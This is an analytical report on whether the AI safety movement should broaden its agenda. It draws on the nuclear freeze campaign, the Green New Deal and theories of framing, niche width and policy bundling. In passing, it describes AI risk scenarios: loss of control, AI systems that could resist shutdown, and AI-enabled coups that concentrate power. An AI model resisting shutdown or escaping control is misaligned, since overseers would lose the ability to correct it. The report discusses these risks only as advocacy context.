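# When risk movements broaden their scope: the nuclear freeze, environmental justice, the Green New Deal and AI safety

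## What it means for a movement to broaden its scope

A movement broadens its scope when it takes on problems, policies or partners beyond its original cause. People in AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, disagree about how much the field should broaden. On the narrow view, the field has two dangers to address. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The second is misuse that kills large numbers of people, such as by using AI to help make a biological weapon. Many in the field care about these dangers chiefly as existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

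A wider agenda would also include power concentration and gradual disempowerment, which could do lasting damage without a rogue machine or a weapon. A still wider agenda would add proximate harms, which people face now or expect soon, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children, and data centres that raise electricity bills.

Power concentration here means the use of AI to gather extreme political or economic power in a few hands. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes an end state in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. They might get there by seizing institutions. For example, a president whose military AI systems obey only him can stage a coup without persuading any soldiers. They might instead grow so rich that governments stop depending on anyone else's taxes, or gain control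 over what everyone else knows. A coup in one country would not by itself meet 80,000 Hours' definition, since no single government makes all the important decisions today. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a different test. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched.

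Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and thinking that people now do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. Voting and consumer choice would become weaker safeguards of human influence, and so would the less visible dependence of firms and states on human workers. This could happen without anyone planning it and without a small group ending up in charge.

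### The dilution objection and the case for allies

Dilution is the loss of attention, money or clarity that an original cause suffers when its movement adds others. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives the fullest version of this objection to broadening. It argues that most people who want AI regulation want it for reasons other than loss of control, so a mass movement would have to recruit on jobs, the environment, inequality and dislike of tech companies. Those causes would then have the advantage, because crowds rally to fixed demands, while safety policy has to keep changing with the technology. Leicht thinks a demand built around a training threshold of 10^25 computing operations would already be unworkable. Safety campaigners also can't watch the risk of extinction fall, as road-safety campaigners can watch deaths fall. Leicht therefore expects the more popular causes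 to take over the movement, and politicians to satisfy it with AI laws that do little about catastrophe. Meanwhile, the protesters' blunders would damage safety experts' standing with officials.

Leicht mostly opposes a single popular movement, which is not quite the same as opposing a broad agenda. He prefers a mix of narrow groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could speak for workers or artists, and together they would cover many issues.

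*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* raises a different concern, that advocates who take up other causes will seem insincere. In its example, an astronomer warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth but posts prolifically about zoning reform between television appearances. Listeners conclude that the asteroid cannot be so urgent, and they start to treat it as one more political cause. But the essay counts preventing humanity's death and preventing its full disempowerment among the central aims of AI safety. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still include gradual disempowerment, and probably power concentration, in the field's scope, but not housing policy.

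The opposing claim is that a narrow cause lacks allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in an AI newsletter, describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On the other side, a network of pro-AI political funds had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the newsletter that the safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other constituencies. Potential allies exist but are scattered. A 2025 essay in Waging Nonviolence from the research group Social Change Lab described existing AI protests as disparate and localised, each directed at a specific harm. If McCoy is right, the field has less to lose from broadening than the dilution objection implies, because a concern that few voters put first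 has little place on the agenda to begin with.

Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues from the political left that people who fear extinction should accept policies they would not otherwise have chosen, just as chemotherapy patients accept the loss of hair and muscle. In the asteroid essay, the same premise of a real emergency is a reason to drop every unrelated cause. The premise alone cannot settle which response is right. That depends in good part on whether added causes bring in more support than they drive away, and on how much of the new support reaches the original problem.

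### Four kinds of broadening

People use "broadening" for four different moves, and evidence about one of them does not automatically apply to the others.

A movement can widen its definition of the problem. 80,000 Hours did this when it listed extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, alongside its top-rated problem, takeover by power-seeking AI. The change affects which research counts as part of the field and which jobs people look for, but it requires no new partners or legislation. Definitions can also narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition still covers risks other than extinction, including labour-market effects and threats to human autonomy.

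Frame extension means presenting a movement's cause as also covering the concerns of people the movement wants to recruit. This differs from widening a definition because the analysis requires it, though the two can look identical from outside. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends power concentration as common ground for a coalition, even where the partners' reasons for worrying about it do not fully overlap. That is a recruiting argument, and it could succeed or fail regardless of how large the risk is.

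Policy bundling puts measures on different problems into one proposal, which legislators must accept or reject as a whole. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act is an example. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres that would last until national safeguards are in place. These would have to ensure that AI is safe and effective, that its economic gains benefit workers, and that it does not raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the House version on 24 June 2026, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*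 (2026). A legislator who wants to slow AI for safety but dislikes the economic conditions cannot vote for the safety conditions alone. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticised the bill on roughly these grounds, as one unwieldy solution to many distinct problems, and noted that it never defines "safe" or "effective".

In a coalition, separate organisations cooperate on a shared demand and keep their own agendas. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced one, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The coalition's declaration contains 33 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed it from the right, and Ralph Nader and the Progressive Democrats of America from the left. The signature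 page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. None of them had to adopt another's position on abortion or taxes. Still, 33 principles make a long shared demand, so the coalition somewhat resembles a bundle. It has more than 50 member organisations, and it also has a chief executive and standing workstreams on policy, messaging and markets, which bring it closer to being an organisation in its own right.

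A multi-issue organisation works on several causes under one name and one budget, so it has to make trade-offs between them internally. Food & Water Watch campaigns on food, clean water, climate and data centres, and in November 2026 *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) added advanced AI itself. A coalition partner that tires of AI can leave with its staff, but when a Food & Water Watch campaigner spends a week on AI, the organisation loses a week of work on drinking water. Leicht worries about safety groups taking up other causes, whereas here a broad group has taken up AI, but the budget problem is the same.

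### Focus and support

People who debate broadening tend to conflate two outcomes, focus and support. Focus is how much attention, staff and money the original cause receives, and how clear its demand is. Support is majority approval, active participation, credibility with elites such as officials and experts, and laws passed.

Focus is hard to measure because a cause's share of a budget can fall while its funding rises. Suppose a group spends its whole budget of $1 million on one cause, then adds two more causes and grows to $3 million. If the original cause now gets 40%, its share has fallen by more than half, but its funding has risen by a fifth. Whether that counts as dilution depends on whether the cause needed money or its leaders' undivided attention. A movement's message can also become less clear even if funding holds up. Sanders's office presented the moratorium bill as a pause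 "to ensure the safety of humanity". The Associated Press report that day, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026), opened with safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. This is what a loss of clarity would look like, though one news lead proves little.

The parts of support, such as approval, participation and credibility, also do not always rise together. In polling for the Pro-Human declaration, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but the crowd in San Francisco was small. (The figure is for the most popular of the 33 principles, so it does not measure approval of all of them.) Legislators can also act without a mass movement. Leicht points to the 99 senators who voted down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, after figures such as Bannon had convinced them that opposition to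 it was genuine. He adds that an organised campaign beforehand might have weakened the effect, because officials would have attributed the opposition to its funders. If so, the campaign would have increased participation but reduced credibility.

Policy can move toward a movement's demands even when the public dislikes its tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group declared that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile, and more moderate groups went on to win policy changes. Policies won through credibility with elites can also be reversed. The same article lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the results of quiet insider work, and the Trump administration rescinded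 it.

### Three precedents and what the evidence can show

Both sides of the AI debate already appeal to history, sometimes the same history. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* blames the partisan divide over climate partly on activists who took up every other cause, but it also blames fossil-fuel lobbying and offers no way to separate their effects. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's hodgepodge of groups and tactics works because the groups agree on one overall goal. This report looks more closely at three American movements.

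The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had a single demand, a verified halt by both the United States and the Soviet Union to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1987 the campaign's organisation merged with SANE, an older peace group with a wider agenda.

Environmental justice grew out of local fights against pollution in poor and nonwhite communities. Most histories emphasize the 1982 protests against a toxic-waste landfill in Warren County, North Carolina. The movement's activists widened the definition of an environmental problem to include who bears the harm, and they pressed older conservation groups to do the same.

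The Green New Deal is the clearest case of bundling. In February 2019, Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a non-binding resolution that combined a ten-year mobilisation against climate change with guarantees of jobs, health care and housing.

The evidence on these movements comes in several kinds, which suit different questions. Case studies can establish the order of events and the reasons people gave for their decisions, but they cannot show how the nuclear freeze would have fared in the 1980s with a narrower campaign. Organisational records, such as budgets, staff lists and membership rolls, are the best evidence on focus. They are weaker evidence on causes, because donations also rise and fall with elections and disasters. Polls measure approval at one moment, and answers can depend on the wording and on which party respondents have heard is in favour. Experiments come closest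 to isolating a cause. Researchers show a proposal to a randomly chosen group and not to another, and the difference in their outcomes is the treatment effect. But the outcome is usually a survey answer given minutes later, with no opponent running advertisements against the proposal, and it doesn't measure who would turn up to a meeting a year later.

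## Why a wider agenda might gain or lose support

### Enlarging the fight

The best-known argument for widening a political fight comes from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He imagined a conflict between Tom and Dick that Harry then joins. Harry's arrival changes the conflict whatever he does, because it upsets the balance of strength. Schattschneider used "scope" to mean the number of people involved in a conflict, not the breadth of a movement's agenda.

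The winning side in a small conflict has reason to keep it small, while the losing side has reason to bring in outsiders. Schattschneider made this argument in his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*. According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes that quote the book, he compared politics to a street fight in which the onlookers are as likely as not to decide the result. He thought it very unlikely that a growing crowd would reinforce both sides equally. One of his examples is the wage dispute, which was a private matter between an employer and one worker until collective bargaining made it a much larger conflict.

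In theory, a movement that is losing among the few people who now pay attention should gain by drawing in more people, while a movement that is winning quietly should not. This fits Alex McCoy's case for allies, since AI safety campaigners cannot match the AI industry's money. It fits less well for safety experts whom officials already listen to.

Even a single-issue campaign enlarges a conflict every time it persuades a bystander to sign a petition, so the argument doesn't require a longer list of demands. Adding causes is just one way to give bystanders a reason to join. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, cite Schattschneider for the idea that a bundle can draw support from different parts of the public.

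His own account of what happens when the subject of a fight changes is less encouraging. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of the same book, Schattschneider (1960) drew the electorate as a circle divided into two sides by a line. If the line turns, some former enemies end up on the same side and some former allies on opposite sides. In the 1890s, renewed hostility between the regions drove apart the western and southern branches of the Populists, a movement of discontented farmers. A movement that adds a cause may change who is on each side in this way, as well as bring more people into the fight.

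Schattschneider expected more intense conflicts to push the rest out of view. He thought a faction had less to fear from a direct attack than from a bigger, unrelated quarrel that took away the public's attention. When a movement chooses partners, the causes that would bring in the most people are also the most likely to take over. Leicht, for example, worries that jobs and dislike of tech companies would crowd out concern about catastrophe. Newcomers can be unwelcome for other reasons too. Wikisum quotes Schattschneider on the Democratic Party, whose rapid growth after 1932 set its old local organisations against the people who had just joined.

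He did not conclude that movements should stand still, and he warned that minorities that insist on continuing an old fight can end up permanently isolated. He offered the scheme as a way of looking at politics and said that a point of view cannot be proved. Because the scheme does not predict which side the crowd will join, it can fit almost any outcome.

### Recruiting on a concern people already have

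Sociologists who study social movements have a more detailed account of how a bystander becomes a participant. They use Erving Goffman's term "frame" for the scheme a person uses to interpret events. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) used "frame alignment" for the process that brings a person's interests and beliefs into line with an organisation's goals. They argued that nobody takes part in a movement without some frame alignment.

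They distinguished four ways to achieve it. In frame bridging, an organisation finds people who already share its view but have no connection to it, for instance by mailing subscribers to a sympathetic magazine. Frame amplification strengthens a value or belief that people already hold. Frame transformation replaces one way of seeing things with another, as when someone who saw AI as a consumer product comes to see it as a danger. Only frame extension broadens the agenda, by adding a concern that is incidental to the organisation's main objective but important to the people it hopes to attract.

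Frame extension should therefore raise participation among people who care strongly about the added concern, and have little effect on anyone else. But it may recruit people only to that concern, leaving them no reason to stay if the organisation later neglects it. If the organisation takes the concern seriously, longer-standing members may object that the group has lost its purpose. Benford (1997), who co-wrote the original article and had also studied such disputes among disarmament groups, was still calling for systematic empirical studies of framing a decade after it appeared.

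Transformer applies the idea of extension to AI without using the term. It suggests that worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance connect to gradual disempowerment and loss of control, and may be a gateway that brings existential risk into the debate. If people with these worries see the connection, this is close to frame bridging, because they already hold most of the relevant view. A warehouse worker who fears replacement by machines may easily accept that governments could also stop needing workers. It is a bigger step to accept that an AI system could resist shutdown. The gateway argument depends on recruits taking that step, so a larger crowd at a protest about jobs would not be enough to confirm it.

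### Alliances built on a shared word

Partners can also unite around a term that they understand differently, without realising how much they differ. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) gives the example of the claim that conscious beings deserve protection. Many people accept it, but some take "conscious" to mean able to feel pain, others able to examine one's own thoughts, and others simply awake.

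An alliance with a vaguely defined agenda grows because of the vagueness, since each added meaning brings in people who care about it. It also resists clarification, because a precise definition would divide its members into smaller groups, each attached to its own meaning. The vagueness can persist through habit, without anyone being dishonest, because alliances that leave the definition open last longer than those that settle it.

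Critch's evidence is thin. It comes from roughly thirty informal conversations held over about ten years and reported from memory. Participants gave 17 different accounts of consciousness, and more than 80% of those who then heard others' answers seemed surprised. Readers objected that the method could not support the conclusion, though one of them still found the concept valuable. Even taken at face value, the conversations are evidence only that people use one word for many things, and the idea that this makes alliances last longer is a conjecture.

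"Safety" is still a plausible case, and *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch's introduction to a series on the subject, lists it as a possible one. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a long-time member of the field, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. It argues that they wanted to make their concern respectable by including ordinary problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, and that this partly worked. The broader meaning also allows a legislator to support AI safety wholeheartedly while thinking only of cars.

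A coalition can have mixed motives without being conflationary. A union and an extinction-focused group might both back a halt to building data centres, one to protect jobs and the other to slow dangerous research. Both know what they are asking for and can tell whether they have got it. If they instead demand that AI be "safe", they may not discover their disagreement until somebody has to define the word in a bill. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill did not define it. Critch's rule is to acknowledge the different meanings openly when working with such an alliance. That seems sensible, but it removes some of the vagueness that made the alliance large.

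### Why generalists may struggle

A vague message does an organisation some harm even if its partners never quarrel. Sociologists developed niche theory by analogy with ecology, where a species that eats many foods competes with specialists in each. An organisation's niche is the range of members, donors and issues it depends on. A wide niche may cause trouble partly because time and money are limited. A group working on AI, housing and drinking water must compete for donations with a specialist in each, with only part of its staff available for each issue.

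The second problem is how audiences judge a group with a wide agenda. Hsu, Hannan and Koçak, in *Multiple Category Memberships in Markets*, argue that people judge things by familiar categories, so something that spans several looks like a poor example of each. They found support for both this problem and the divided-effort problem in data on eBay auctions and American feature films. Olzak and Johnson (2018), in *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations*, applied the argument to environmental groups and tested it on how long they survive. They argue that a distinct niche conveys an organisation's purpose more effectively. For example, a reporter who wants a comment on AI catastrophe will more easily think of a group known only for that issue.

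In the 1977 article that introduced niche theory to sociology, Michael Hannan and John Freeman expected specialists to do better in stable conditions and generalists in unstable ones, according to AcaWiki's summary, *The population ecology of organizations*. The 1977 article contained no empirical evidence, and it is hard to say in advance what counts as stable for a movement. But AI politics looks unstable. A group devoted to one bill may have nothing to do once the bill dies, whereas a broader group can move its staff to whatever legislators take up next.

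The effect of a wider agenda also depends on an organisation's size. In *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, Carroll and Kovács combine the penalty for a wide niche with the efficiencies of being large. If both effects are strong, organisations have to be either focused or large to survive. A national environmental group could then add AI to its work because its scale would offset the penalty, while a twelve-person AI safety group that added three causes would face the penalty without the benefits of scale.

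All of this concerns organisations, and a movement can be broad even if no organisation in it is. In *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) describes how activists in Chicago's gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender movement combined groups with quite different approaches to reform into one coherent movement identity. A movement of the kind Leicht prefers, with separate groups representing separate constituencies, would have a similar structure. Niche theory is therefore a much stronger objection to multi-issue organisations than to coalitions.

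### Why voters may reject the whole package

The remaining arguments for a loss of support concern people deciding whether they like a proposal. Advocates bundle policies in the hope that each voter will find something attractive in the package. This works only if voters focus more on what they like than on what they dislike.

Negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad attributes more heavily than good ones, could make a wider agenda less popular. Suppose a voter rates a climate measure at +3 and an added measure at −2. With equal weights, the package scores +1 and the voter supports it. If negatives count double, it scores −1 and the voter opposes it. Loss aversion could have a similar effect, because people expect a loss to hurt more than an equal gain would please them. Marshall and colleagues offer both as possible explanations for why none of the bundles in their survey experiment increased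 support, but they did not test the psychology separately.

A partisan cue is a feature of a proposal that people use to tell which political side it belongs to. A party's name and a politician's endorsement are obvious cues, but Marshall and colleagues argue that a policy's content can also be one. Most Americans do not hold tightly organised political views, so they look for clues about what people like them support. Even a conservative with no opinion about a commission on racial equity may take its presence as a sign that liberals wrote the whole bill.

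The two explanations are easy to confuse because they often predict the same losses. They differ for a package that contains something from each side. If partisan cues drive opinion, the mixed cues may partly cancel, so conservative opposition should soften. Under negativity bias, the same package gives everyone something to dislike. The gap between liberals and conservatives could then narrow because liberals withdraw their support, which would count as less polarisation even if no conservatives were won over.

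### A worked example

A wider agenda can lose voters while gaining activists. In an example with invented numbers, 100 voters decide first on a narrow policy, and then on a bundle that adds a measure popular with liberals.

| | Number of voters | Support the narrow policy | Support the bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 40 | 32 (80%) | 34 (85%) |
| Moderates | 20 | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Conservatives | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12.4 (31%) |
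| Total | 100 | 60 | 58.4 |

The bundle raises support among liberals by 5 percentage points and lowers it among conservatives by 9, so total support falls from 60% to 58.4%. If it also doubles the share of liberals who become activists, from 2% to 4%, activists rise from 0.8% to 1.6% of all voters. In a city with a million voters, the movement would lose 16,000 supporters and gain 8,000 activists.

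Whether that is a good trade depends on how the decision is made. In a referendum that needs a simple majority, both versions pass and the lost support hardly matters. If the narrow policy had started at 51 percent, the same loss would have defeated it, at 49.4 percent. Activists matter more when few people take part, as in a party primary or a planning meeting, or when legislators already have public approval but feel no pressure to act on it. They matter less if the bundle also provokes opponents. If it created 8,000 new activists on the other side, the movement would gain no advantage at the meeting and would have fewer supporters outside it.

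The make-up of the electorate can reverse the result. With these effects, the bundle breaks even when liberals outnumber conservatives by nine to five, and above that ratio it gains voters as well as activists. The same bundle could therefore gain support in a liberal city and lose it statewide. A movement that already has most of its natural supporters also has few voters to gain by pleasing them further, for reasons unrelated to psychology. Liberals begin at 80% support, so they can add at most 8 voters to the total, whereas conservatives still have 16 to withdraw.

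A movement can gain activists and still do less work on its original problem. Suppose a movement doubles in size, but the veterans start spending half their time on the added cause and the newcomers spend three-quarters of theirs on it. The original cause then has the equivalent of 0.6 full-time activists, down from 0.8. Leicht fears this kind of dilution, which a count of members would not show.

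### Where the theories disagree

A popular, nonpartisan addition would help to distinguish the theories. Suppose a climate bill also pays for road and bridge repairs. The repairs carry no strong partisan cue and give people little to dislike, so neither explanation predicts much loss of support. If frame extension works, people who care about roads should become more favourable to the bill. If support falls anyway, the more likely cause is the one niche theory describes, which is that people find the package hard to categorise.

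The effect on support is harder to predict when an agenda deliberately includes both left and right. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose endorsers range from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader, is counting on mixed political cues to reassure people. But negativity bias implies that its 33 principles could lose support on both sides by giving each more to object to. A test would compare support for the shared demand alone with support for the full list, separately among liberals and conservatives.

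If Schattschneider is right, widening the agenda should help a campaign that was obscure or losing more than one that already had majority approval. Negativity bias would not produce this difference, because voters would dislike an unwelcome addition regardless of how the campaign was doing. Checking this requires membership and turnout figures from the same period as the polls.

If niche theory is right, a small group that takes on several causes should have more trouble raising money and surviving than a coalition of specialists with the same combined agenda. But if voters are reacting to the content of a proposal, the kind of organisation that wrote it should make no difference.

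The theories also differ in what should happen over time. If the gateway argument is correct, people who joined over jobs or surveillance should become more willing to support measures against loss of control the longer they stay. If the movement is a conflationary alliance, it should grow at first, then split or settle for a vague law when its members have to define what they want.

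## The nuclear freeze in archives and case studies

The nuclear freeze campaign began with a decision to narrow its goals. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed shared goals they could reach. In mid-1979 she suggested two, a freeze on nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad, but by December she had dropped the second. Wittner reconstructs the choice in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, partly from an interview with her twenty years later.

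### One demand, addressed to both sides

Forsberg announced the change in a speech to Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear coalition. Its member groups already wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She asked them to keep that demand but address it to the Soviet Union as well, and told them that the great majority of Americans would then agree.

Polls suggest why she was right. Kemper, in *More than a FREEZE*, reports that in 1984 about 85% of Americans thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy, more than 80% wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, and 82% opposed disarmament by the United States alone. A joint halt fitted all of these opinions, but a demand for American restraint alone conflicted with the last. The figures date from after the campaign's peak, but Kemper adds that American views on nuclear weapons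 had scarcely changed since the Second World War. If so, the campaign gave people a proposal that matched what they already thought, and did not need to convert them or win them over by frame extension.

Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. In it, she argued that a freeze would preserve the balance between the American and Soviet arsenals and open the way to deep cuts later. Calling for a freeze before disarmament helped the campaign at home, according to Kemper, but set it apart from the European peace movements, which generally demanded disarmament from the start.

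Forsberg and a fellow activist also drew up a plan running to 1984. Organisers would first win the support of the peace groups, then major interest groups, then the general public, and would enter electoral politics only at the end.

### What the single demand won

In November 1980, activists in western Massachusetts moved faster than the movement's leaders had planned and, to the leaders' dismay, put the freeze on local ballots. It won in 59 of 62 towns. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, points out that these districts also voted for Ronald Reagan, whose administration later expanded the nuclear arsenal. The ballot question covered only the freeze, so a Reagan voter could support it without giving up much.

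The organisers worked to keep the support of that kind of voter. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis, in the middle of the country. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. On 12 June that year nearly a million people gathered in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. Its theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", combined two demands, and nobody knows how many people came for each.

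That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Some histories count eight states because they leave out Wisconsin, which voted in September rather than November. Wittner calls this the largest single-issue referendum in American history, covering about a third of the electorate. More than 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favour, according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame.

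Polls showed more support for the freeze than the referendums did. Five surveys in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as six surveys the year before. Among people with an opinion, that is 78% support, 18 points more than the freeze won in the referendums. The gap is hard to interpret because the places that voted were not a random sample of the country and administration officials had campaigned against the measures, but it does suggest that some of the support was weak. Kemper cites a review of the polls that found people wanted a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined, inspectors could verify it, and the two arsenals were about equal to begin with.

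The freeze campaign was a coalition in the strict sense, in that its demand stayed narrow while a very wide range of organisations endorsed it. Every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze, as did 25 national labour unions, the American Nurses Association and the US Conference of Mayors. Many of these organisations had never before taken a position on defence.

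The movement had more difficulty in Congress. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. The movement had asked for an immediate halt, but the measures in Congress let the president decide "when and how" to achieve one. According to Cortright, the text grew from 16 lines to 152 over 15 months as members added qualifications. Leon Panetta, a Democratic congressman, told his colleagues that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution".

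The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was non-binding, and the Republican-led Senate rejected a similar one. In the same month, Kemper notes, the House released $625 million to test and deploy the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads.

### Pressure to take on more

Each limit in the Call disappointed part of the wider peace movement. Some activists thought that the United States, as the inventor of nuclear weapons, had a duty to dismantle its own whatever the Soviet Union did. In Common Dreams' *Framing Matters*, an activist who went to jail for protests at a weapons laboratory recalls distrusting a campaign that sometimes seemed more interested in halting the arms race than in abolishing it. The freeze's organisers were wary of civil disobedience, and some of their campaigners eventually founded a separate group, American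 Peace Test, to practise it at the Nevada test site.

NATO planned to install American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and European activists complained that the freeze movement gave too little priority to stopping them. A freeze would have covered these missiles, but only once both superpowers had agreed to it, which might have come too late. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) describes how European activists toured the United States in the spring of 1982 and agreed with the freeze movement to work together against the deployment, which did not require rewriting the Call.

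Military intervention, the subject Forsberg had dropped, became an issue again because of American policy in Central America, but it stayed largely outside the freeze campaign. By 1986 the country had about 500 peace organisations with budgets above $30,000, which Kemper sorts into separate strands for arms control, opposition to intervention, and non-violence. Activists in these strands disagreed about what causes wars. Freeze supporters emphasised rivalry between great powers, which a treaty between two governments could ease. Opponents of intervention saw American foreign policy as part of a larger problem of global inequality and human rights abuses, which a treaty with Moscow would not address.

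Similar arguments went on inside local groups. In a 1993 article on disputes within the nuclear disarmament movement, the sociologist Robert Benford distinguished disputes over the diagnosis, over the remedy, and over how to present the cause so that people would respond. In Austin, Texas, for example, freeze groups agreed about the danger but not about whether to focus on its underlying causes. This choice affects scope, because a group that blames the arms race on militarism or on the arms industry has reason to campaign against much more than nuclear weapons.

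In California the campaign narrowed its agenda as it grew. Harold Willens, a millionaire active in the Democratic Party, joined in 1981 and brought money, press attention and respectability. He also worked to strip the ballot text of links to other issues, such as moving arms spending to civilian uses, one of Forsberg's long-term goals. Organisers collected more than 700,000 valid signatures, twice what they needed. Some activists resented the interference, and Kemper thinks the final text was tame. The episode shows that large donors and a statewide vote can push a movement to drop causes, whereas a coalition of activists might have pushed it to add them.

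### The White House tries to split the coalition

Reagan's staff themselves wanted to bring other issues into the freeze debate. Peterson traced the plan through memos in the Reagan presidential library. Officials noticed that the freeze had many Catholic and evangelical supporters who agreed with the president about abortion and school prayer, while the activists running the campaign were mostly liberal and secular. They hoped religious conservatives would gradually stop supporting the freeze if those issues became more prominent.

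The Catholic bishops, who had urged a halt to the arms race, were an obvious target for the White House. After Republicans lost ground among Catholic voters in the 1982 midterm elections, a December White House memo proposed using "the abortion question" to take the offensive away from the bishops. Insiders called abortion a public relations goldmine because they expected it to divide the bishops over which issue mattered more.

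Officials also hoped to recruit evangelicals as a counterweight. In April 1982 Red Cavaney, who handled the White House's relations with outside groups, assumed that virtually all evangelicals would back the president. He suggested the television preacher Pat Robertson as a leader of Christian opposition to the freeze. But a poll published in 1983 found that evangelicals favoured the freeze by three to one, the same margin as other Americans.

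Reagan also said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement, though the FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield in space. Peterson thinks this was the administration's first counter-offer to the freeze that caught the public's imagination.

There is little sign that the attempt to divide religious supporters worked. National support was as high in 1983 as in 1982, and the House passed its resolution after the plan was under way. But the memos Peterson uses are evidence of what officials intended, and he has no series of polls showing whether particular Catholics or evangelicals changed their minds. He argues that the plan failed because the White House underestimated how afraid people were of nuclear war.

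The plan still indicates that Reagan's advisers shared Schattschneider's view of how much damage an unrelated quarrel can do. The freeze campaign had no position on abortion, so a bishop could oppose both abortion and the arms race without quarrelling with his allies. If the campaign had adopted its secular organisers' views on such questions, it would probably have helped the White House create that quarrel.

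### Why peace groups set up separate campaigns

Before the freeze, American peace groups had twice created a new organisation to pursue a limited demand. Kleidman, in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, compared the freeze with the Emergency Peace Campaign, which tried to keep the United States neutral as the Second World War approached, and with the campaign against nuclear testing. He used archives, interviews and his own experience as a freeze activist.

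A few permanent organisations, with paid staff and a small number of volunteers, keep the peace movement going in quiet years. Kleidman argues that groups built for survival are often bad at absorbing thousands of newcomers, and that this is one reason they set up separate bodies for big campaigns. These bodies also let pacifists and non-pacifists cooperate on one or two popular goals while their own organisations kept their wider agendas.

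Rivalry also played a part. In 1936 the pacifist groups feared that a permanent new organisation might outgrow them. The internationalists in the coalition had mixed feelings about neutrality and did not want a lasting lobby for it. The staff therefore closed the Emergency Peace Campaign before its planned two years were up.

Kleidman's figures show how much the three campaigns differed in size and design. The test ban column covers SANE (the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy), the larger of that campaign's two organisations.

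| | Emergency Peace Campaign (1936–37) | SANE, test ban campaign (1957–63) | Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign (1979–86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest annual budget, in 1984 dollars | Almost $2 million | No more than $760,000 | $1.3 million |
| Paid staff at peak | 200 | 12 | 25 nationally, about 55 in state and local groups |
| Local chapters | Almost 1,700, most with one or two activists | 175 | 1,800 |
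| Volunteer activists | 3,000–4,000 | 4,000–7,000 | 45,000–72,000 |
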